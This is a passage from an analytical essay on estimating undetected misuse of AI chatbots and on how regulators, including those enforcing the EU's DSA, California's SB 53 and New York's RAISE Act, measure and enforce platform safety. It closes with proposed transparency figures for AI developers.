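Reviewing the most suspicious conversations helps more. If reviewers read 100,000 conversations from the riskiest 1% and found no misuse, the upper limit for that group would be 30 per million, or 0.3 per million of all conversations. But they would learn nothing about the other 99%, where a capable attacker who splits a plan into innocent-looking questions would probably be.

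### Comparing two incomplete lists

Another method uses the overlap between two independent searches. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. A company could compare the confirmed cases that its classifiers found with those that users reported.

Suppose the classifiers find 400 cases, users report 150, and 30 cases are on both lists. The classifiers caught 30 of the 150 reported cases, or 20%. If they caught the same share of all cases, the 400 they found are 20% of the total:

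total = 400 × 150 / 30 = 2,000

The company knows of 400 + 150 − 30 = 520 cases, so neither search found about 1,480 of the estimated 2,000. Because only 30 cases appear in both searches, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 1,400 to 2,600 for the total. The estimate also depends on the company recognising when two records describe the same case. If it failed to match ten of the 30, the estimate would rise to 3,000.

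The bigger difficulty is that the two searches have to be independent, meaning that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. But blatant abuse is usually easier for both software and people to spot. The next table has the same counts of 400, 150 and 30, but the true total is 3,000 cases.

| Kind of case | All cases | Found by classifiers | Reported by users | On both lists |
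|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 27 |
| Subtle | 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | 3,000 | 400 | 150 | 30 |

The overall calculation still gives 2,000, a third too few. If the company can tell blatant cases from subtle ones, it can estimate each kind separately. That gives 300 × 90 / 27 = 1,000 blatant cases and 100 × 60 / 3 = 2,000 subtle ones, both correct. But it can do this only for differences it knows about, and the estimate for subtle cases would be based on only three matches.

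Dependence can also push the estimate up. If a filter blocks most forbidden posts before anyone sees them, users can report only the posts it missed. The lists then hardly overlap, so the formula produces a very large total even though the filter works well.

The method also can't count cases that have no chance of appearing on one of the lists, such as misuse in a private chat that only the offender sees. For these, reports from police or security firms would be a better second list than user reports, provided investigators can trace an attack to an account.

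### Planted cases and test purchases

A company can estimate recall, the share of violations its safeguards catch, by planting violations itself so that it knows the total. Its testers write conversations that clearly break the rules and send them through ordinary accounts without telling the reviewers. If the safeguards flag 160 of 200 planted conversations, recall on those cases is 80%, plus or minus about 5.5 percentage points. Testers can also count how many requests the model refused, how many the filters flagged and how many led to a ban. They can measure false alarms by planting harmless conversations that look suspicious.

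The result applies only to the kinds of misuse the testers thought of. Real offenders may write in another language, spread a request over several weeks or use a trick that no tester knows. New test accounts may also look unusual in ways that make them easier or harder to catch.

OpenAI's October 2025 figures illustrate the gap between a test and real use. They measure how well ChatGPT responded to people in distress, not how well filters detected them. OpenAI ran its previous and updated models on more than 1,000 conversations for each kind of distress, chosen because a model was likely to fail on them. It also estimated how much less often the updated model gave poor answers in real use.

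| Subject | Poor answers on the test, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

All three subjects improved on both measures, which is good evidence that the update helped. But the test overstated the improvement for two of the three, and OpenAI warns that its error rates don't represent average traffic. Someone who knew only the test results would expect ChatGPT to fail in one of every eleven real conversations about suicide, when the true rate could be much lower.

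Outsiders can also test an AI service by opening an ordinary account and asking for something forbidden. Inspectors in many countries test shops this way by sending teenagers to try to buy alcohol, so they can estimate the share of shops that sell to teenagers without relying on the shops' own records. The campaigners who posed as a 13-year-old on ChatGPT did something similar, but had too few conversations to estimate a rate.

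An independent tester has less reason than the company to choose easy cases. But outside testers see only the AI's answer and any warning or ban, so they can't tell whether a filter flagged the conversation for review. The company's terms may forbid such tests, and a test involving child abuse material could be a crime. Evaluators also measure how much effort experts need to get past a company's safeguards.

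### From misuse to harm

Even a perfect estimate of undetected misuse would still be a number of acts, and acts differ enormously in the damage they do. They also differ in how much the AI system contributed. Someone who asks a chatbot for instructions that are on the first page of any search engine may be just as dangerous without it. For each kind of misuse, the harm that AI adds is

added harm = number of cases × (average harm with AI − average harm if the same people had used other means)

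The figures in the next table are invented.

| Undetected misuse | Cases | Harm per case with AI | Harm per case without AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | 1,200 | $500 | $400 | $120,000 |
| Instructions easily found elsewhere | 300 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Malware | 40 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $1.2 million |

Malware makes up under 3% of the cases but 91% of the added harm. If the company stopped half of the scam messages and missed 20 more malware cases, the number of undetected cases would fall by more than a third, yet the added harm would rise by about 40%. Severity scores, such as the one Anthropic gave to the hackers it banned, can help a company avoid mistaking a drop in undetected cases for a drop in harm.

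The harm that would have happened without AI is the hardest to estimate, because nobody observes what a scammer would have done without a chatbot. Researchers can give comparable groups the same harmless stand-in task, let only one group use AI, and compare the results. This measures ability under test conditions, but it doesn't show whether a real criminal would have had the patience to do the work by hand, and AI may matter most for people who would otherwise have given up.

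The answer also depends on which alternatives count. Suppose a scammer does $500 of harm with either of two rival chatbots and $400 without a chatbot. Each company can truthfully say that its product adds no harm, because the scammer would otherwise use the other one. Together, the two chatbots add $100 of harm, which neither company's calculation includes.

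## Rules that demand results: outcome-based regulation and its problems

A regulator that distrusts counts of staff, bans and reports could try to limit harm directly. The law might cap the amount of misuse on a chatbot, or charge the developer for every victim, and let the developer choose its methods, including how many moderators to employ. But somebody would have to measure the harm, and the laws that now apply to AI developers mostly avoid that problem by regulating something else.

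### Means, management and results

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in. A rule can prescribe the means a company uses. It can require a management process, in which the company identifies its own hazards, plans how to control them and keeps records. Or it can set a result and leave the company to decide how to achieve it. The chatbot rules in the table are invented examples.

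| What the rule covers | Example for a chatbot | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Check every uploaded image against a list of known abuse images | Companies are alike and their technology is stable |
| Management | Assess the risks of each new model, write a plan and follow it | Companies differ, and results are hard to measure |
| Result | Give real help with fraud in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations | The government can measure the result at low cost |

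The Mercatus Center points out in its guidance on drafting rules that few real rules are purely one kind. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces rules about results to the Code of Hammurabi, which punished a builder with death if his house collapsed and killed the owner. A scam message written with a chatbot is harder to spot than a collapsed house, and harder to trace to its source.

AI developers change their products every few months, so a law that prescribed a particular filter would soon be out of date. Most of the harm happens where neither the company nor the government can see it. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, these conditions favour management rules. US regulators faced a similar problem after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. Since 1992, American companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals have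 had to analyse what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it and make sure staff follow them.

The weakness of a management rule is that a company can write a good plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer model this choice. Let M be what the company gains or loses by carrying out its plan, and P the penalty it expects for not doing so. It carries out the plan only if

M > −P

If better safeguards cost €10 million and save the company €4 million in lawsuits and lost customers, M is −€6 million. A €50 million fine with a 10% chance of being imposed gives a P of only €5 million, which is less than the €6 million loss, so the company doesn't carry out its plan. When a plan would pay for itself, requiring companies to write one is enough. Massachusetts hopes for this with its toxic chemicals law, which requires companies to plan how to use less of the chemicals but not to carry out the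 plans. Safeguards against misuse often slow down a product or turn away paying users, so requiring companies to plan them will rarely be enough.

### Where the laws on AI and platforms fit

The DSA's requirements for yearly risk assessments and audits are management rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that very large platforms must also reduce the risks they find, with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The word "effective" makes this requirement partly about results, though the DSA doesn't set a level of harm above which a measure counts as ineffective.

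Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, test their models for dangerous abilities, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report serious incidents. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 27 signatories in late 2025, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under the act since August 2026.

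California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works in much the same way. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. This encourages companies to follow their frameworks, but also to promise little in them, since a vague framework is hard to break.

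New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to a rule about results, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators then agreed to amendments that made the act much more like California's.

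In December 2026 the EU also began banning AI tools that undress people in photos. That ban is easier to apply than a limit on harm, because an inspector can see what a tool does without counting its victims. None of these laws sets a maximum amount of misuse.

### Counts that a law creates

Some laws require companies to report numbers they might otherwise never have published. California's SB 243, which has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they did so, and the office must publish the data.

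If an operator's referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000, it can argue that its software now recognises distress it used to miss, so more people saw a hotline number when they needed one. A critic can argue that the companion attracts lonely people and makes some of them worse, so more users reach a crisis. The increase is consistent with both explanations, and with a looser trigger that shows the hotline to anyone who types "I'm dying of boredom". The law also counts referrals rather than people, so one user who sees the notice 30 times adds 30 to the total.

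The operator's interpretation is probably the better one in the first years, while companies are still building the detection that the law requires. A sharp rise in referrals per user is much more worrying once an operator has not changed its software for a year or two. The law also requires operators to describe their protocols, which may help readers notice when the software changed.

A count required by law can depend heavily on how the company does the counting. A 2017 German law on online hate required large platforms to report complaints about illegal content twice a year. For the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints, while Facebook reported 886. Facebook counted only complaints sent through a special form that users had trouble finding, and left out those from its ordinary reporting button. In 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook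 €2 million, a case cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). The fine was for under-reporting complaints, not for the amount of hate on the platform.

### When a number becomes a target

Counts are already hard to interpret, and they become harder when a regulator attaches rewards or penalties to them, because people then gain by changing them. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that the indicator would also distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

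Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related point about the money supply in 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Unlike Campbell's warning about people who bend the rules, Goodhart's applies even when everyone is honest. Hotline referrals may track good detection today because operators send them only when they detect distress. If the state started praising operators with many referrals, the easiest response would be to show the hotline more often, and referrals would no longer track detection.

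Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why a target can do damage without any cheating. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A simplified version for a chatbot company has two. Let a be its effort on a task the regulator can measure, such as answering user reports within a day, and u its effort on one the regulator can't, such as looking for subtle misuse that nobody has reported. The company gains k from each unit of either, perhaps through its reputation, and the regulator adds a reward of b for each unit of a. The same staff do both jobs, so more of one makes the other costlier, by an amount that depends on c, a number between 0 and 1. The company's payoff is

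payoff = (k + b) × a + k × u − (a² + u²)/2 − c × a × u

and it does best by choosing

a = k/(1 + c) + b/(1 − c²)

u = k/(1 + c) − c × b/(1 − c²)

The reward b raises measured effort and lowers unmeasured effort. In the next table, k is 6, c is 0.5, and a unit of unmeasured work is worth three times as much to the public as a unit of measured work.

| Reward b | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort u | Value to the public (a + 3u) |
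|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The regulator's figure would triple while the public became worse off. In this version, the reward does harm whenever the unmeasured work is worth more than 1/c times as much as the measured work (here, twice as much). If the two were worth the same, the reward would help. It also helps if one task makes the other easier, for instance because user reports give investigators their best leads.

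Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with a weak reward or none. They also proposed splitting the work, so that people with unmeasurable tasks don't lose time to measured ones. For example, a moderation company could keep a team of investigators who are exempt from the deadline for answering reports.

### Ambulances and emergency rooms in England

Managers in England's health service faced unusually strong pressure to meet targets. From 2001 the government rated hospitals and ambulance services from zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets, and chief executives with poor ratings could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the effects in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

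Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the target counted towards star ratings, some managed only about 40%. Afterwards even the worst reached nearly 70%. Hospital emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer, but by the spring of 2004 the official figure was 5.3%.

Some of this reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just under eight minutes. Services also defined life-threatening calls differently, so these calls made up under 10% of emergencies in some areas and over 50% in others. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when patients came through the door.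 Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance.

Official figures later showed 96% of emergency patients finishing within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. The survey implies that 23% stayed longer, the same share as in the official figures for 2002. Waits may still have improved, since patients may misjudge how long they waited and the 2002 figure may also have been too low. But the official fall from 23% to 5.3% isn't reliable evidence of the size of any improvement.

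Better evidence of a real gain comes from planned operations. Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), compared England with Scotland, which didn't penalise managers in the same way, and found that long waits fell more in England. The targets apparently did shorten waits for many patients, and that gain would have been lost if the government had abandoned them because of the gaming.

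Bevan and Hood didn't recommend abandoning targets either. They wanted more auditing and less predictable measurement, so that managers couldn't prepare for a known week or threshold. A regulator that sets a deadline for answering notices could do this by choosing its sample of cases after the period ends.

### Results that come too late

Cary Coglianese argued in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that support for rules about results rested more on theory than on evidence, and that such rules can fail when the measurement is poor. For example, regulators limited emissions from diesel engines but measured them in a standard test, and Volkswagen's software detected the test and cleaned the exhaust only while it lasted. Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, which summarises a study by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, describes a similar scandal over truck engines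 in the 1990s. An AI developer could pass a regulator's test in the same way by tuning its safeguards to known test questions.

Results can also take years to appear. On 1 January 1993 New Zealand brought in a building code that told builders what a house had to achieve, such as keeping water out, instead of how to build it. The government wanted more innovation and efficiency, according to *Regulating the Building Industry* (Layton). Many builders adopted new kinds of outer wall that trapped water, often over untreated timber that rotted quickly. The damage could stay hidden behind the walls for years, while builders went on using the same methods. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of $11.3 billion for the financial liability.

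The leaky homes don't prove that rules about results always fail. Officials had to approve each house when it was new, so they had to predict whether an unfamiliar wall would stay dry, and they often predicted badly. New Zealand replaced the system in 2004, but *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the new one was still based on performance, though more conservative. The government evidently blamed the checking more than the principle of regulating by results.

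The problem is worst for catastrophes, which may come without warning. In a hypothetical example, one AI developer has a 1% chance each year of enabling a catastrophe and another has a 5% chance. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for the safer company and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for the more dangerous one. Ten quiet years are likely in both cases, so a regulator can learn little from them about which company it is dealing with.

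Penalties don't solve this either. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the safer developer's 1% risk imposes an expected loss of $1 billion a year on other people. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. It would turn down a safeguard that cost $200 million a year even if it removed the whole risk. A duty to assess the danger and act on the findings at least applies before any harm occurs, which is a good reason for SB 53 and the EU's code to rely on one.

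### Judging effectiveness without a harm count

Supporters of outcome-based rules can reply that regulators don't need an exact measure of harm, because experienced inspectors can judge whether a system works. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, has tried this approach on a large scale. Its inspectors used to check mainly whether countries had the right laws and agencies. Since 2013 they have also rated each country on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether it prosecutes launderers and confiscates criminals' money.

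FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had serious trouble taking effective action. Someone who checked only the laws would have seen a great success, so even rough ratings of effectiveness were worth making.

But critics doubt that FATF measures outcomes. Ronald Pol argued in *Anti-Money Laundering Effectiveness* (2018) that its "outcomes" are mostly actions by authorities, whereas a true outcome would be less crime. Prosecutions and confiscations measure activity, and a country can have more of them because it has more laundering. In the same year, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* that the evaluations used too little data to establish whether the system worked. FATF's inspectors can find out that a country never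 uses its laws, which is valuable, but they can't tell whether laundering has fallen.

### X's good report and the Grok investigation

The DSA offers a test of how well management rules and reporting duties work for online services. Trujillo and colleagues graded eight social networks' reporting for the second half of 2025 on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave X's transparency report 5 for formatting, 4 for consistency and 5 for completeness. Weighted 1, 2 and 3, these grades average 4.67, which tied X with Facebook and Instagram for the best score. But X's entries in the EU's public database scored 1.00, the worst of the group. Nearly all of the entries described the content as synthetic media, and X reported making practically all of the decisions without automation on the day the content appeared, which the researchers found implausible.

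In late December 2025, near the end of the period covered by X's well-graded report, users began asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress people in photos. The campaign group CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. That suggests a total of about 23,000, though sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't establish 23,000 as a minimum.

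On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before releasing those functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle treated the investigation as still open in early December.

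X's high grade is consistent with the scandal because Trujillo and colleagues judged how well X reported its moderation, not how well it moderated. X's risk assessments are more troubling. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". By contrast, the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) includes such material among the most prominent and recurrent risks. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put the chatbot's audience at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year.

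The case supports management rules in one respect. The Commission can penalise X for skipping an assessment that the law required before release, without proving how many images Grok made or who was hurt by each one. It is much easier to prove that a document is missing than that a safeguard is. But an assessment protects nobody if a company can leave out its riskiest product and the regulator objects only after the damage.

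### Audits and the Commission's tougher reading

Independent audits are supposed to catch such omissions. Under the EU's audit rules, one negative conclusion on any obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A company can turn a negative opinion into a positive one by correcting a single failing, even a late or incomplete document, while its users face the same dangers as before. Where later audits were more favourable than the first, they are good evidence that compliance improved but weak evidence that harm fell. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers how auditors could sample content and have lawyers assess it, which would base audits more closely on what users see.

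The written reports have drawn similar criticism. Thirty lawyers, researchers, campaigners and regulators examined them at a workshop in October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), which Vergnolle co-wrote, concluded that large platforms were putting the formalities of reporting ahead of its substance. The common template introduced since then has dealt with some of the complaints about format but doesn't cover risk assessments. The article opposes a rigid template for those because companies could fill it in without saying anything about their own services.

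The Commission has begun to reject assessments of that kind. It fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million after finding that its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping rather than about Temu's own service (Sarah K, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, CCDH, 2026). In preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence of how many such children used the platforms.

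A case from 3 December 2026 comes closer to judging results. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says people in the EU saw scam advertisements billions of times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified this risk in its first four annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged. The Commission treats this as evidence that Meta's measures weren't effective. If that reasoning stands after Meta's reply and any appeal, a platform could break the DSA by reporting the same risk year after year without reducing it, even though no law sets a maximum number of scams.

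Court challenges may limit how far the Commission can go. In late 2025, it issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, partly over blue checkmarks that could mislead users. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its violations, according to BSS/AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X is still trying to have the case annulled, and Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government has applied to support X in court.

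### Whether harmful posts fell under the DSA

On the DSA's second anniversary, the Commission celebrated the number of moderation decisions that platforms had reversed. That number measures activity, and it would have been higher if platforms had made more mistakes.

Few studies have tried to measure the harm itself. StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, compared the share of harmful content among Facebook posts by Polish and Lithuanian accounts before and after the law. A small AI model, GPT-4o mini, flagged posts that might be harmful, and larger models checked them. This process identified 959 harmful posts from 2023 and 1,392 from 2024. The centre found some improvements on Facebook but could not claim that the platform had improved overall.

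The counts depend partly on how many posts the researchers examined each year, so the rise from 959 to 1,392 doesn't mean that harm grew by 45%. The design has more serious limits. The larger models check only the posts that the small model flagged, so they can remove its false alarms but can't find the harmful posts it missed. The study covers one platform and two countries, and it counts what people posted, not how many others saw it. It has no comparison group, so a heated election could hide a real benefit. And 2023 is a poor "before" period, because the DSA's strictest duties had applied to Facebook since late August of that year. The study gives reason to doubt that the law brought a large and rapid improvement, but it can't rule out a modest one.

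By contrast, the European Observatory of Online Hate's *A Positive Sign That the DSA Is Working?* analysed 90 million messages from September 2023 to May 2024 and found that toxicity began to fall in February 2024, when the DSA took full effect. The timing is weaker evidence of the law's effect than it seems, because most of the large platforms in the sample had already been under the strictest duties for six months. The rules changed more for smaller services in February, yet toxicity fell on the large platforms, while 4chan, Gab and Minds stayed highly toxic. Those three may have ignored the law, but that would do little to explain why toxicity on the large platforms began to fall then. The Observatory calls for more research.

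Tests with known illegal content are less ambitious but easier to interpret. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) found that platforms removed only about half of the illegal content HateAid reported, even though it complained again after refusals, and that removal rates on Facebook and Instagram had declined significantly. Re:Baltica's *Digital Services Act Fails to Protect Baltic Users from Harmful Content* (2025) describes a much smaller test, in which 21 reports to four services led to one removal. Szczepanski's *Online Hate Moderation* (2026) reports that, in the EU's own monitoring of its code of conduct on hate speech, platforms removed 60.6% of reported content in 2025, compared with about 64% in 2022. A fall that small could come from a different mix of reports, but there is no sign of the increase one might expect from a law that made removal procedures compulsory.

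Removal rates still don't measure harm directly, because a post can do most of its damage before anyone takes it down. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025) concluded that delays had kept platforms from reducing people's exposure to illegal content.

Even sympathetic accounts of the DSA tend to cite effort rather than results. CFG contrasts the disappointing Facebook study with Romania, where public anger over manipulation on TikTok led to an investigation and the platform strengthened its protections. As evidence, it says TikTok labelled political content better, opened an election centre and added 120 experts on manipulation. Those are inputs and activities, and they don't show whether Romanian voters saw less manipulation.

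## A better set of disclosures for AI developers

AI developers could publish figures that track misuse far more closely than counts of bans, reports or staff do. They could produce most of these figures with methods that social networks already use. Researchers and campaigners have been asking for better figures since 2018, but their proposals cover only part of what is missing.

### What earlier proposals ask for

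Human rights organisations and academics wrote the Santa Clara Principles for social networks in 2018, and a wider coalition later revised them. Under the revised version, companies should publish, ideally every quarter, how many posts and accounts they acted against, which rules were broken, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. They should also disclose decisions they reversed without an appeal, who or what flagged the content, and how accurate their automated tools are in different languages. Twelve major companies have endorsed the principles, including Apple, Google and Meta. Because the principles are mainly meant to ensure fair treatment of users whose posts or accounts are removed, the figures mostly cover the action companies took and not the violations they missed.

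In *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked developers for the missing information. They want each developer to define the kinds of harmful output, explain how it looks for them and report how often each kind occurred. They also want it to analyse how well its filters and enforcement work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reporting these rates is affordable because a small sample is enough to estimate them. For example, software can pick out conversations about medicine, and an expert can judge whether the chatbot's advice was wrong.

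*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a standard form for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. The paper recommends putting the information in one place, in a fixed structure and with enough context to interpret it. Under its proposal, every company would report the same items, chosen by someone other than the company, and give the method behind each figure. Its example of a missing method is Google's comparison of its Gemini model with GPT-4 on a well-known test. Gemini got 32 worked examples and a prompt to reason step by step, while GPT-4 got five examples and no such prompt.

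Bommasani and colleagues distinguish the misuse violations a company detected from all misuse violations, and suggest estimating the total by random sampling. A company that won't disclose something should leave the field visibly empty and, where possible, explain why. The researchers also compared their 100 items with six government policies and found that 57 appeared in none of them.

### How developers score on usage, misuse and impact

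The same research group runs a yearly index that gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that drop comes from changes to the index, since 55 items were new, others had become stricter, and the group of companies was different. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

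The table gives the share of points that seven of the companies earned in the areas closest to misuse.

| Company | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release | Acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% | 100% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% | 80% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% | 60% |
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% | 80% |
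| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% | 69% |

Companies disclose their rules much more readily than what happens once people use their models. Even high scores reveal little about harm, because the "impact" items cover which products and customers use a model and whether the company has assessed its benefits, but not the damage it does. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, reported to the index that they lack data on how their customers use the models.

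Two items deal directly with misuse. A company meets one by disclosing misuse incidents and the other by publishing statistics on how it enforces its usage policy. The number of banned accounts is one such statistic, so a company could get a perfect score for its policy without outsiders knowing how much misuse occurs. Wan and colleagues also found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, so outsiders lack a good denominator for calculating a rate of misuse.

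A newer review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It examined 13 providers, a partly different group that includes Microsoft and Cohere (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI. Providers also report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

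### Seven figures that would track misuse

The following table sets out a fuller set of disclosures.

| Figure | Denominator | Method | Uncertainty | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence by severity: conversations in which the model gives real help with misuse | All conversations, with a separate rate for each level of severity | People label a random sample | Margin of error, or an upper limit if the sample contains no cases | Narrow the rules, or move cases to a milder level |
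| Planted cases caught: tests in which the safeguards stop the tester from getting real help | All planted cases | Outsiders write the cases and use ordinary accounts | Margin of error; real offenders may know other tricks | Recognise the testers' accounts, or choose easy cases |
| Time to action: time from an account's first misuse to a ban or restriction | Misusing accounts in the random sample, including those the company never acted on | Reviewers search each account's history for the first misuse | The sample contains too many heavy users | Start the clock when software raises a flag |
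| Return of banned users: people who are back within 90 days | People banned for misuse | Match payment, phone and device details | A minimum, because careful users leave no match | Look less hard for matches |
| Error rate: bans that a second reviewer finds wrong | All bans, whether or not users appealed | Reviewers judge a random sample without seeing the first decision | Margin of error; reviewers disagree on hard cases | Leave out bans with little evidence |
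| Usable reports: reports with enough information for the authorities to act on | All reports filed | The authority judges them | Authorities give feedback on only some reports | Stop reporting difficult cases |
| Log of changes: dated changes to rules, filters and counting | None | Label one sample under both the old and the new rules | Margin of error on the difference | Describe a major change as a minor one |

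The disclosures include the prevalence of misuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, as do Bommasani and colleagues. Both proposals would divide it by type of harm. Dividing it by severity as well keeps a fall in spam from hiding a rise in malware.

Three other items extend existing requirements or recommendations. Reports under the DSA include the median time a platform takes to act, but if the clock starts when software raises a flag, the median leaves out the days or weeks when nobody noticed the misuse. Under the Santa Clara Principles, companies should report successful appeals and the accuracy of their automated tools. Re-reviewing a random sample of bans would also find wrong bans that users never appealed. Stating methods is one of Bommasani and colleagues' principles, and a log of changes to those methods would add the date of each change and its effect on the numbers. Readers need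 this log because a change in how reviewers work can change the numbers, as when Meta's prevalence figures rose because its reviewers got better training.

None of the three proposals covers planted cases, returning users or usable reports. Planted cases are one of the few ways to provide the analysis Narayanan and Kapoor want of how well filters work. Tracking returning users matters because OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's first account but missed a second, so the ban achieved less than it seemed to. A count of usable reports would help prevent a repeat of Amazon's case, in which a million mistaken reports made a filing total look like evidence of a crime wave.

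### Staff figures that are worth publishing

Headcounts could stay in the report as supporting data, but two other staffing figures would be more useful. The first is the backlog, the number of flagged conversations that have waited more than a day for human review. The second is how long reviews take, including the slowest cases. If half of urgent flags get a review within an hour but a tenth wait three days, reporting only the median would leave out the dangerous delays.

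The third disclosure is reviewer coverage by language and hour. The Santa Clara Principles already ask companies to disclose the languages and locations of their moderators. But a company with ten Polish speakers who all work weekday mornings has nobody to read a threat written in Polish on a Saturday night. A table could show how many of the week's 168 hours have a qualified reviewer on duty for each language.

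The last disclosure is whether safety staff have the authority to delay a release, and how often they have used it. If they delayed nothing in a year, every product may have been ready, or the staff may have been afraid to object. A company could clarify the figure by also publishing how many delays the staff requested and who overruled them.

### A fivefold rise in bans

A hypothetical example shows how these figures work together. A developer's bans rose from 100,000 in one half-year to 500,000 in the next. In each period, reviewers labelled 400,000 randomly chosen conversations, outside testers planted 500 serious cases, and second reviewers checked 2,000 bans.

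| Figure | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Minor misuse | 0.40% | 0.20% (0.32% under the old rules) |
| Serious misuse | 0.060% ± 0.008 | 0.030% ± 0.005 |
| Extreme misuse | None found | None found |
| Planted cases caught | 60% | 80% |
| Misusing accounts stopped within a day | 35% | 55% |
| Banned users who returned | 30% | 20% |
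| Wrong bans | 4% | 10% |
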